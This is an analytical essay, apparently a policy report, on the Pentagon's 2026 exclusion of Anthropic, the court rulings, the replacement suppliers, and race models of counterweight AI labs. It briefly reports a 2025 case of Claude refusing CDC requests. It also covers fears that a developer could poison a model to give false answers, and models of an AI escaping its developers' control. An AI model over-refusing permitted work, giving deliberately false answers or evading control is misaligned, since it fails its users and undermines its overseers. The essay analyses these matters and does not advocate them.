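On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Both men objected to a company dictating to the armed forces, and neither mentioned China or a race.

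Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3. Officials more typically give the label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." Within days of the designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

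The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, and did not defend that part of his order. He had not withdrawn it by late August, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The two sides disagree about three events that Michael used to justify the designation.

Anthropic says its question to Palantir about the Venezuelan raid was routine, while Michael wrote that it raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. News reports that Anthropic gave to the appeals court say the company raised concerns about the use of its technology in the raid. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

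Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their two limits. Lin read this as an offer to relax the limits occasionally and found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other say over operations. Still, an officer would understandably hate having to call a company during a battle.

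The most serious accusation was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Anthropic answered that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. The government produced no evidence against this and stopped making the accusation in the California case. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide a fault in some future version. That worry is harder to dismiss because nobody can fully inspect a language model, but for the same reason it applies to every developer.

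A model can also refuse instructions because of its ordinary training. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. No one has suggested that this was deliberate. The incident makes Michael's fear of a refusal at a critical moment more plausible than his fear of sabotage. Testing or a second model would help protect against such a refusal.

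### Eight new agreements

Michael turned to OpenAI, which announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. xAI joined OpenAI in the classified systems, and by early March Michael was also trying to bring in Google. Ma reports that he said on a podcast that he had no favorites and wanted to give every company "the same exact terms because I need redundancy".

By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Michael said the Pentagon would "never again" be "single-threaded", or dependent on one model. He called the agreements a statement of support for the armed forces "for all lawful use cases". According to Washington Technology, Rand Waldron, who sells Oracle's cloud services to governments, told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that officials want to replace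 Anthropic with four model providers rather than one. He said different models will probably suit coding, logistics and targeting.

Waldron's figure of four is closer than the Pentagon's eight to the number of suppliers that could replace one another. The eight include Oracle, which mainly provides the computers that other companies' models run on, and Nvidia, whose main business is chips.

On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Palantir's systems had moved months earlier, according to Vincent. Michael added that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute, because the leader in AI changes monthly or even weekly. This was the argument about keeping up, whereas in March he had emphasized a sudden loss of service.

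### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court.

Congress passed the older law in 2010. It covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On March 26, 2026, Lin suspended the measures under this law along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, and on August 27 she ruled that they were illegal. She found that

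- the older law is aimed at covert acts, and a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary,
- Hegseth never seriously considered milder measures, as the law required,
- the government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, although nothing was so urgent as to prevent it, and
- officials were punishing the company for criticizing them in public, which violates the First Amendment.

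On the last point, Lin relied on the timing and the officials' words. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude, and nobody called the company untrustworthy until the dispute became public. She also thought it inconsistent to threaten Anthropic with a law for essential suppliers and then declare it a danger. That inference is weaker than it looks, since a buyer's dependence on a supplier can be what makes the supplier dangerous.

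Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and she didn't order it to use Claude. She also wrote that it could have dropped Anthropic through ordinary purchasing rules, with the company's help. The Associated Press's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

Challenges under the other law, from 2018, go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April its judges declined to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war. On September 25 they upheld the exclusion two to one.

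Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use, and Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't stay with an old version forever. The judges did not require Hegseth to examine every use of Claude by every contractor before making "a clean break". They also rejected the retaliation claim because, in their view, he had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions about AI policy.

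Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed with words such as "sabotage", must mean something deceptive, and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic has to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reading is broad. Every AI developer shapes its model through training, so the same reasoning would let a defense secretary exclude any of the eight new suppliers. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that description is equally true of Claude's replacements. Someone who thinks the military should have this much freedom in choosing its tools may not mind, but a law that permits excluding every supplier gives no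 reason for excluding Anthropic in particular.

The two rulings can both stand. Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The judges disagree about Hegseth's motive, though they reviewed different acts. Lin's evidence is strongest for the sweeping bans of February 27, which applied even to agencies with nothing to do with defense. The contract dispute alone more easily explains the decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems.

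Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower purpose. The request was still pending in the second half of November, and for now the label under the 2018 law remains in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

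### How well the replacements work

Michael says the change has "been great". He told the reporters in September that military users of the Maven system like newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and find Grok far faster than either. His account is useful, but he is the official who ordered the change, and he offered no test results. The users were also probably comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude, because the Pentagon had been removing Anthropic's products since March.

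An official who uses GenAI.mil gave Vincent a less favorable account. With a personal Claude subscription at home, this person can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The complaint was about the portal, which offers no way to connect other software to the models, build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. A worker would be just as slow there with Claude, so the Pentagon might gain more from improving the portal than from adding another model.

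In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that the Pentagon was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems and that it was still unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. But the reports of struggle they cite date from March, six months before Michael's figure of 90%.

Trump's six-month deadline for replacing the model passed on August 27, and two weeks later a tenth of the classified work had still not moved. If a replacement ordered by the president takes more than half a year, the Pentagon is far from the "commercial velocity" that Hegseth wanted in January. The next replacement should be quicker, because several companies have now done the slow work of connecting to classified systems.

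Nobody has published the total cost of changing suppliers. Contractors paid some of it, and will presumably try to recover it from the government. Trade associations told the California court that their members had faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and needed to re-engineer products that used Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars overall in 2026. These estimates come from parties who wanted to win a lawsuit, but even a fraction of these losses would make changing suppliers expensive.

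Meanwhile, parts of the government wanted more from Anthropic. On April 7, the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and offered it to government partners. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around that time.

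Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. Officials could answer that a distrusted company's model is safer to use for finding software flaws than for helping choose targets, because an agency is no worse off than before if the model misses a flaw. But they would then be conceding that the risk depends on the task, and the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from all of its systems at once.

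### Redundancy as a reason to add suppliers

Suppose each supplier is unavailable 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, because of technical faults, disputes, or anything else. If two suppliers fail independently, both are out at once 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year. Adding a second supplier that is no more reliable than the first therefore cuts the time without AI by a factor of 20.

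Suppliers rarely fail independently. They may use the same data centers, depend on the same chips, or run inside the same contractor's software. Suppose that 2 of each supplier's 5 percentage points of downtime come from a cause that stops both. Their separate faults will also sometimes coincide, which adds about 3% × 3% = 0.09%. Both are then out about 2.1% of the time, more than eight times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent.

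A third supplier helps enormously with independent failures and hardly at all with shared ones:

| Time per year with no model | One supplier | Two suppliers | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All failures are independent** | 18 days | 22 hours | 1 hour |
| **2 of the 5 points are shared** | 18 days | 7.6 days | 7.3 days |

Even with eight suppliers, the buyer in the bottom row would have no model for at least seven days a year. Once it has a second supplier, it should spend its money on removing the shared cause.

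For the Pentagon, one such cause is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and licenses to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT and Grok inside that system protects against the loss of a model, but not against a failure of the system or a dispute with Palantir. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to run and oversee key parts of its AI, above all the data, though they accept that this would be inefficient and expensive at first. Hegseth's order on replaceable parts is a cheaper step in the same direction, provided program managers enforce it against their biggest contractors.

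### Whether redundancy can justify leaving a supplier out

Suppose the Pentagon has two suppliers, each unavailable 5% of the time for independent reasons, and one forbids autonomous weapons. The military would have no model for autonomous weapons 5% of the time, but for uses that both suppliers permit, it would have no model only 0.25% of the time. Excluding the restrictive supplier would raise that 0.25% to 5% without making a model available more often for autonomous weapons.

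Excluding a supplier matters less when there are many others. With three already installed, losing a fourth adds only about an hour a year when no model is available, if failures are independent. By September, the Pentagon may therefore have lost little redundancy by excluding Anthropic. In March it was losing a great deal because the other suppliers weren't ready, and it avoided a gap only by continuing to use Claude in the war with Iran after calling it a risk.

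The wish to keep up is a clearer reason to include Anthropic. If four companies are equally likely to have the best model in any given month, a buyer that excludes one will lack the best model for an average of three months a year. Michael's observation that the lead may change every week is an argument against any permanent ban. How much this matters depends on the size of the lead, and in April some officials evidently thought the lead in cybersecurity was large enough to matter.

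Michael's better argument for exclusion is that a developer might "poison the model" so that it deliberately gives false answers. Redundancy, which protects against outages, is little help here, because a buyer whose two models disagree knows that something is wrong but not which one to believe. Adding suppliers makes the problem worse. If each has a 1% chance of supplying a corrupted model, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 7.7%. A careful buyer would leave out any supplier much more likely than the others to supply a corrupted model.

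But the buyer would need evidence about that supplier. The government's lawyers conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, and they reported no wrongdoing from the Pentagon's audit of the Anthropic software it already had. The government's remaining reason was a loss of trust, based mostly on Anthropic's public statements and questions. That is a good reason to buy elsewhere, but a weak basis for a label that also stops contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

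The designation may have made other companies more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, but it may also make some reluctant to sell to the Pentagon at all. The trade associations told the court that their members fear similar treatment without any prior findings or process, which should concern a buyer who wants many suppliers.

### Whether identical terms make suppliers alike

Michael wanted to give every supplier the same terms. This makes sense for redundancy, because a backup has to be available for the same work as the system it replaces. If ChatGPT fails during an operation, commanders can't rely on Grok to take over if its developer forbids what they were doing.

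Suppliers that accept identical terms can still offer models that differ in most useful ways, including speed, the tasks they do well, and the mistakes they make. But the developers no longer differ in what they will allow. That can be a real loss when a refusal carries information. If a company that has tested its model thoroughly won't sell it for autonomous weapons, the buyer learns something about the model from a seller that is giving up money by refusing. Under a lawful-use clause, a developer can still warn the Pentagon, but the warning is easier to ignore because the developer gives up no money by making it.

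The same terms can also create a shared cause of failure. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI in March over the same two uses that Anthropic had refused to permit. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. If a scandal over surveillance or an autonomous weapon set off protests like the one at Google in 2018, the staff of every supplier would have the same grievance at the same time. Engineers could still leave, even though contracts would make it harder for the companies to withdraw.

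Michael therefore wants suppliers that use different technology but agree about how it should be used. By contrast, people who start a new laboratory to counter a rival they distrust usually want a developer that has similar technology but makes different decisions about it.

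## New developers founded as alternatives

A counterweight lab is a company whose founders want to keep a rival they distrust from leading AI development alone. Sam Altman gave this reasoning in a May 25, 2015 email to Elon Musk, included in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection of messages from Musk's later lawsuit. Altman asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and answered "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first." Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

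The full argument needs more than Altman put in his email. Someone who founds a counterweight lab has to believe that

- somebody will build powerful AI whether or not the new lab exists,
- the present leader would be dangerous on its own,
- the new lab can get close enough to the lead to matter,
- it will be more careful or public-spirited than the leader, and will stay that way once it has to compete, and
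- the good it does outweighs the danger of adding another competitor.

### Whether someone would have built it anyway

Altman's first premise is plausible if it means that someone will eventually build powerful AI, but founding a lab also affects when that happens. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015. A leader with no serious rival can take its time. Google had invented the transformer, but OpenAI's ChatGPT set off the current boom in late 2022. Nobody can say how long Google would otherwise have waited to release something similar, but if it would have waited several more years, OpenAI brought powerful AI closer for everyone.

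The premise also becomes truer as more people act on it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for it. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm the firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Each firm is right that the others would carry on without it, but all would be better off if nobody raced.

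Governments apply the same premise to countries. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Why OpenAI's founders distrusted Google

Musk testified that OpenAI essentially began with a conversation he had with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab run by Demis Hassabis. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes an email in which Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, wrote in 2017 that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship".

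This is thin evidence against Google. Musk's story rests on his own memory of an argument with a friend, and the emails contain more suspicion of Hassabis than examples of anything he had done. Hassabis took the more cautious side in one dispute about safety. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a January 2016 exchange in which he told Musk that publishing AI openly was "actually very dangerous". Sutskever then wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right recruitment strategy for now, and Musk replied "Yup".

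A better reason for distrust than Hassabis's character is that if AGI gives its owner enormous power, no single company should have it, however decent the people in charge. The same argument applies to OpenAI, which was meant to be the counterweight. In September 2017, while Musk was negotiating for majority ownership of a new for-profit OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever told him that it was a bad idea "to create a structure where you could become a dictator". In the same email they told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgment either, because they didn't understand why he so badly wanted to be chief executive.

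### What OpenAI gave up to keep up

Altman's June 2015 plan made safety "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear what that meant, five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide. Researchers' pay wouldn't depend on what they built. Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

Within 18 months, Musk was having doubts. He wrote in December 2016 that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because "Sense of urgency is not as high." Computing costs soon made the problem worse. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that AGI would need somewhat less than $10 billion of hardware, far more than donors were giving. According to OpenAI (2024), which published selected emails to defend itself against the lawsuit, Musk and the other founders agreed that summer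 on a for-profit company as the next step. They then fell out over who would control it.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he put the chance of OpenAI mattering compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it changed dramatically. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI later gave Microsoft an exclusive license to its language model GPT-3. Altman defended the deal to Musk in October 2020, saying that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". Musk replied that it looked hypocritical and that OpenAI should at least change its name.

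OpenAI overtook Google, which shows that a lab founded as a counterweight can reach the frontier. But it got there by giving up much of its openness and its reliance on donations. The justification for each step was that a lab too weak to compete with Google couldn't be a counterweight to it, and a founder who accepts this reasoning has no obvious point at which to stop making such changes. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, argued in January 2018 that a lab that couldn't seriously compete might even make things worse by publishing discoveries for Google to copy and scale up.

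In an email that same month, Brockman wrote that OpenAI had to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook and be unwilling to destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". He also wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

Some of the testimony in 2026 concerned whether OpenAI's leaders kept to that spirit. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, said Altman had claimed that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need review by the company's deployment safety board (Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*). Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023, described a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written to the board of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later signed a letter asking for Altman's return, which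 he said was an attempt to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman told the court that he believes he is honest and trustworthy, and that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*).

The witnesses had been on different sides of a bitter dispute, and Murati's account concerns one model. The events of 2023 are better evidence about OpenAI's design. The founders had given a nonprofit board power over the company so that profit wouldn't decide everything, but when the board used its greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, he was back within days. That was a serious failure of the safeguard, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI made the world more dangerous than Google alone would have.

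On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt had told the jurors that Musk ultimately cared about beating Google, not about OpenAI's nonprofit status. The emails partly support this. In November 2018, Musk told Gabe Newell, a video game executive, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as "an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind" and would try through Tesla instead.

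### Anthropic and xAI

In 2021, Dario Amodei and several colleagues applied the counterweight argument to OpenAI itself and left to found Anthropic. *Artificially incautious* describes them as defectors who were uneasy about OpenAI's approach to safety. They also made an argument that isn't in Altman's 2015 email. They thought some dangers might appear only in the most capable models, so researchers studying those dangers need to work where such models exist. This gives a lab a purpose even if it never leads, but the lab still has to pay for frontier models, so it has to sell them in competition with the company its founders left.

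Anthropic, which began by worrying about one American rival, has since also argued that American developers, itself among them, should stay well ahead of Chinese ones. In an essay about 2028, it says the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. To do so, they would have to stop China from evading export controls on chips and from training its models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic expects a large lead to help Western experts engage with Chinese experts on safety.

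According to OpenAI, Musk started xAI in March 2023. That month he also signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he launched xAI's model Grok before the end of the year. He said that other companies were teaching their models to be politically correct and that he wanted one that seeks the truth. At the trial he compared AI to a very smart child, saying that parents can't control such a child once it grows up but can teach it to be honest and good.

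Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was skeptical, remarking before the jury came in one day that Musk was creating a company in the same field "despite these risks" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). Musk can answer that a pause would have bound everyone, and that without one it is better to compete than to leave the field to people he distrusts. That argument is consistent, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic could also use it to defend starting their companies.

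The argument for founding an alternative developer applies whenever capable people trust themselves more than they trust the leading one, so it can be repeated indefinitely. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. By 2023, the wish for one counterweight to Google had led to three new frontier developers.

### The race to the top

Amodei replies that a careful developer can change how its rivals behave, a process he calls a "race to the top". The developer adopts a precaution and shows that a company can do so and still compete. Customers, employees and officials then ask its rivals why they don't do the same, and the rivals copy the precaution to protect their reputations.

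The best example of a new developer influencing its competitors is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months. Anthropic's example probably helped, but the British government had also asked the leading companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

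Developers have a worse record on precautions that cost them business. Frontier Voices' *Competition* says that in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the core pledge of its scaling policy, a promise about what it would never train. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic that month, Altman told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter of solidarity. Altman made a deal with the Pentagon the same week. Frontier Voices adds that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic the same terms, so OpenAI may have got some of what Anthropic wanted, but it still took business that Anthropic had lost by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

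A model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offers qualified support for the idea of a race to the top. In the model, a firm that credibly commits to moving carefully leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This effect depends on the commitment being credible, and a pledge that the company can drop after two and a half years is not very credible.

Gan finds that when one lab slows down a little, its rivals may slow down or speed up. With three evenly matched labs, the others slow down only if the prize for commercial leadership is worth more than three times the business each lab keeps regardless. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. With two labs, the rival always slows down a little. For the others to slow down with four labs, the prize has to be worth more than eight times the business each keeps regardless. A small act of restraint is therefore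 less likely to spread when there are more labs, which is a drawback of founding a new one as an alternative.

### American open-weight models

A customer who fears depending on OpenAI or Anthropic can download an open-weight model, which its developer can't later take away. In 2026 the open-weight model attracting the most attention was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some people in Washington wanted to ban Chinese models. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* reports that entrepreneurs and investors in Silicon Valley strongly resisted the idea because they feared a ban would give Anthropic and OpenAI more power. Many of them wanted an American open model as powerful as the Chinese ones.

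Several companies are trying to supply open-weight models. Mira Murati's new company, Thinking Machines, made its first model open-weight, Nvidia offers the Nemotron family, and OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025. Investors valued Reflection AI, one of the Pentagon's eight new suppliers, at $25 billion before it had released any model.

Bill Gurley of the investment firm Benchmark wrote in an op-ed that nearly everyone in the AI economy has a reason to prefer an open foundation, except "the big incumbents Anthropic and OpenAI". As an investor, Gurley has his own reasons to want cheaper models for the companies he backs. But customers have good reason to worry about relying on one or two vendors, and AI bills have been rising steeply.

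The argument for an alternative to the closed American leaders is separate from the argument that the alternative should be American. For a customer who wants such an alternative, a Chinese open-weight model works just as well as an American one, which is why many investors opposed the ban. An American model is necessary only if the Chinese one has something wrong with it, such as a hidden fault, or if the United States loses by letting the world build on Chinese technology.

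Open-weight developers are harder to fund because they give away the models they spent money to build, whereas closed developers charge for every query. Nvidia can afford to give models away because people who run them need chips. A new lab without another business will be under pressure to keep its best work private, as OpenAI was when it first needed billions.

### Europe and a supply of its own

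On June 12, 2026, the US government cut off European access to the latest Anthropic models. A day earlier, experts affiliated with MIT, Google DeepMind, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other organizations had published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario about this kind of weakness. In it, a European civil servant can't persuade her superiors to invest in AI quickly, and by 2031 the European Union is close to falling apart.

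The scenario's main recommendation is to make Europe the best place in the world to build data centers, with special AI zones and lighter regulation. This would give Europe enough computing power to run the best models. The scenario also recommends guarantees of access to those models.

In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Jo Caudron replies that such a plan would deepen the dependence it is meant to end. The data centers would run American models on American chips. He argues that American law would still apply to those systems even on European soil, so nobody could guarantee access. In his view, Europe can't win the race for the most powerful model and would only remain permanently third if it tried. It should focus instead on putting AI to good use across its economy and society, where "the most useful" models matter more than the most powerful. He compares a frontier model to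 a Ferrari, which doesn't help someone trying to improve transport in Paris. He considers open-weight models good enough for most of what companies and governments do.

Caudron's advice is convincing for translation, paperwork and customer service, where last year's model already works well. It is less convincing where an opponent may have a better model. If attackers use the newest model to find flaws in a bank's software, the bank is less safe defending itself with an older one. Open-weight models also remove only part of Europe's dependence. Europeans can keep a copy they have downloaded, but unless they train their own models, they depend on a developer in the United States or China for the next version.

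He also tries to refute the fear behind the race, that whoever builds the most powerful AI will dominate everyone else. He says no superpower could use AI as a military or economic weapon without bringing down the entire world order. But Washington had just withdrawn an important technology from its allies, and the world order survived. A government can use a lead in AI to pressure others without going to such extremes.

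### How extra developers change the risk

In several models, adding developers increases the danger. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The cut harms the team only when it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n equal teams, so the expected harm to the team shrinks as teams are added. When enmity is at its highest, skill matters little (µ = 1) and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 67% with three and 80% with five.

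Armstrong and colleagues conclude only that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. If skill matters four times as much as risk-taking (µ = 4), up to four teams take every precaution, and a fifth raises the risk from zero to 20%. A third team can also reduce the risk slightly. When enmity is 0.1 and each team knows its own capability, the risk falls from 39% to 38% according to the formulas, because the best of three teams is usually more capable and can take more precautions.

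The same model shows how a founder's distrust affects the decision to join. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out what each team can expect to gain. Suppose a third team is deciding whether to join two others, with µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities:

- If it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, staying out is worth nothing to it and joining is worth 0.11. It joins, and the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.
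- If it thinks a rival's success is half as good as its own, staying out is worth 0.5 and joining 0.44. It stays out, because two teams on their own would take every precaution.

A founder who exaggerates how bad the leader is will therefore join a race that a calmer person would leave alone.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume the whole industry shares a fixed pool of resources. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. It also makes a catastrophe less likely, but only below a critical number of firms, because firms spend some of the added resources on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

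Gan's model of labs in a takeoff period gives these results for different numbers of labs:

| Racing labs | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Three** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four or five** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to win the prize from and reduces the fraction of the danger that each lab counts as its own. The figures assume that, at a given speed, the total danger is the same regardless of the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own full share of danger, labs don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

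In the table, going from two labs to three causes a much larger increase than going from three to four, and adding a fifth causes none because the labs have already put all the computing power they can into research. If the real industry is already racing that hard, a new lab may do less harm than OpenAI's founding did.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that the number of developers would matter less if they bore more of the losses from their failures. It says this is why drug companies don't all cut safety to compete with one another.

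These models mostly treat the labs as alike, but the counterweight argument depends on the newcomer being more careful. Suppose the leader, working alone, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. When a newcomer arrives, the leader hurries and its risk rises to 30%, while the newcomer's is 15%. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 22.5%, up from 20%. Although the newcomer's risk is half the leader's, it has to win more than two thirds of the time to bring the overall risk below 20%.

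Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a role for one kind of new developer, a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. It could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. According to the University of Chicago article, Switzerland is advancing a similar approach. A public lab wouldn't need customers to survive, so it might prioritize safety for longer than OpenAI did, unless the government funding it decided that it had to win the AI race.

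### If every lab published everything

Gan finds that open publication could end the contest without any rule on speed. If every lab immediately published all its findings about AI capabilities, none could get ahead, so none would improve its chance at the prize by hurrying.

Publication would also remove the hazard externality. Each lab's work would speed up everyone a little, so the lab would give the time saved and the danger added the same proportional weight. In the model, the labs then slow to exactly the pace a common rule would set.

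Real publication would fall well short of this:

- A lab that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long.
- A lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed that research up.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too, and Gan's model leaves them out.

The catastrophe in Gan's model is also mainly an AI that escapes its developers' control. The model doesn't count deliberate misuse of published methods, and the risk of such misuse is a strong reason to keep dangerous findings private. A lab that publishes while its rivals don't gets little of the benefit, because they can use its discoveries without sharing their own, as Karpathy warned. Releasing an open-weight model doesn't come close to meeting Gan's condition either, because the developer can keep its training methods secret and its next model private. OpenAI, for example, has released open-weight models while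 selling access to stronger closed ones.

### The dangers of one dominant developer

A single lab would be safest in Gan's model if only the number of labs mattered, but the model covers only catastrophes, not abuses of power by a lab whose AI works perfectly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk, told the court that whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big and growing advantage. A sole developer with AGI could set its own terms for governments as well as customers.

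This can reverse the result of the earlier example. Suppose that abuse of power is as bad as a catastrophe, and that a lone leader adds 10 percentage points of risk this way while two labs that can check each other add only 2. The total risk is then 30% with the leader alone and 24.5% with the newcomer, and the newcomer no longer has to win most of the time to be worth having. People will usually favor another lab if they fear tyranny more than accidents, and oppose it otherwise.

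If everyone relies on one developer's models, that developer is also a single point of failure. The same fault can appear in hospitals, banks and armies at once, and all of them are affected if the developer withdraws its models. Having more developers reduces this danger, but several American ones wouldn't protect Europeans if the US government ordered them all to withdraw.

Outside checks on an AI developer are weaker when there is no other developer to compare it with. A rival can show that a precaution is practical or find a flaw the leader missed, and a researcher who objects to one lab's conduct can move to another. But the freedom to leave can also weaken the checks inside a company. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board agreed to reinstate him.

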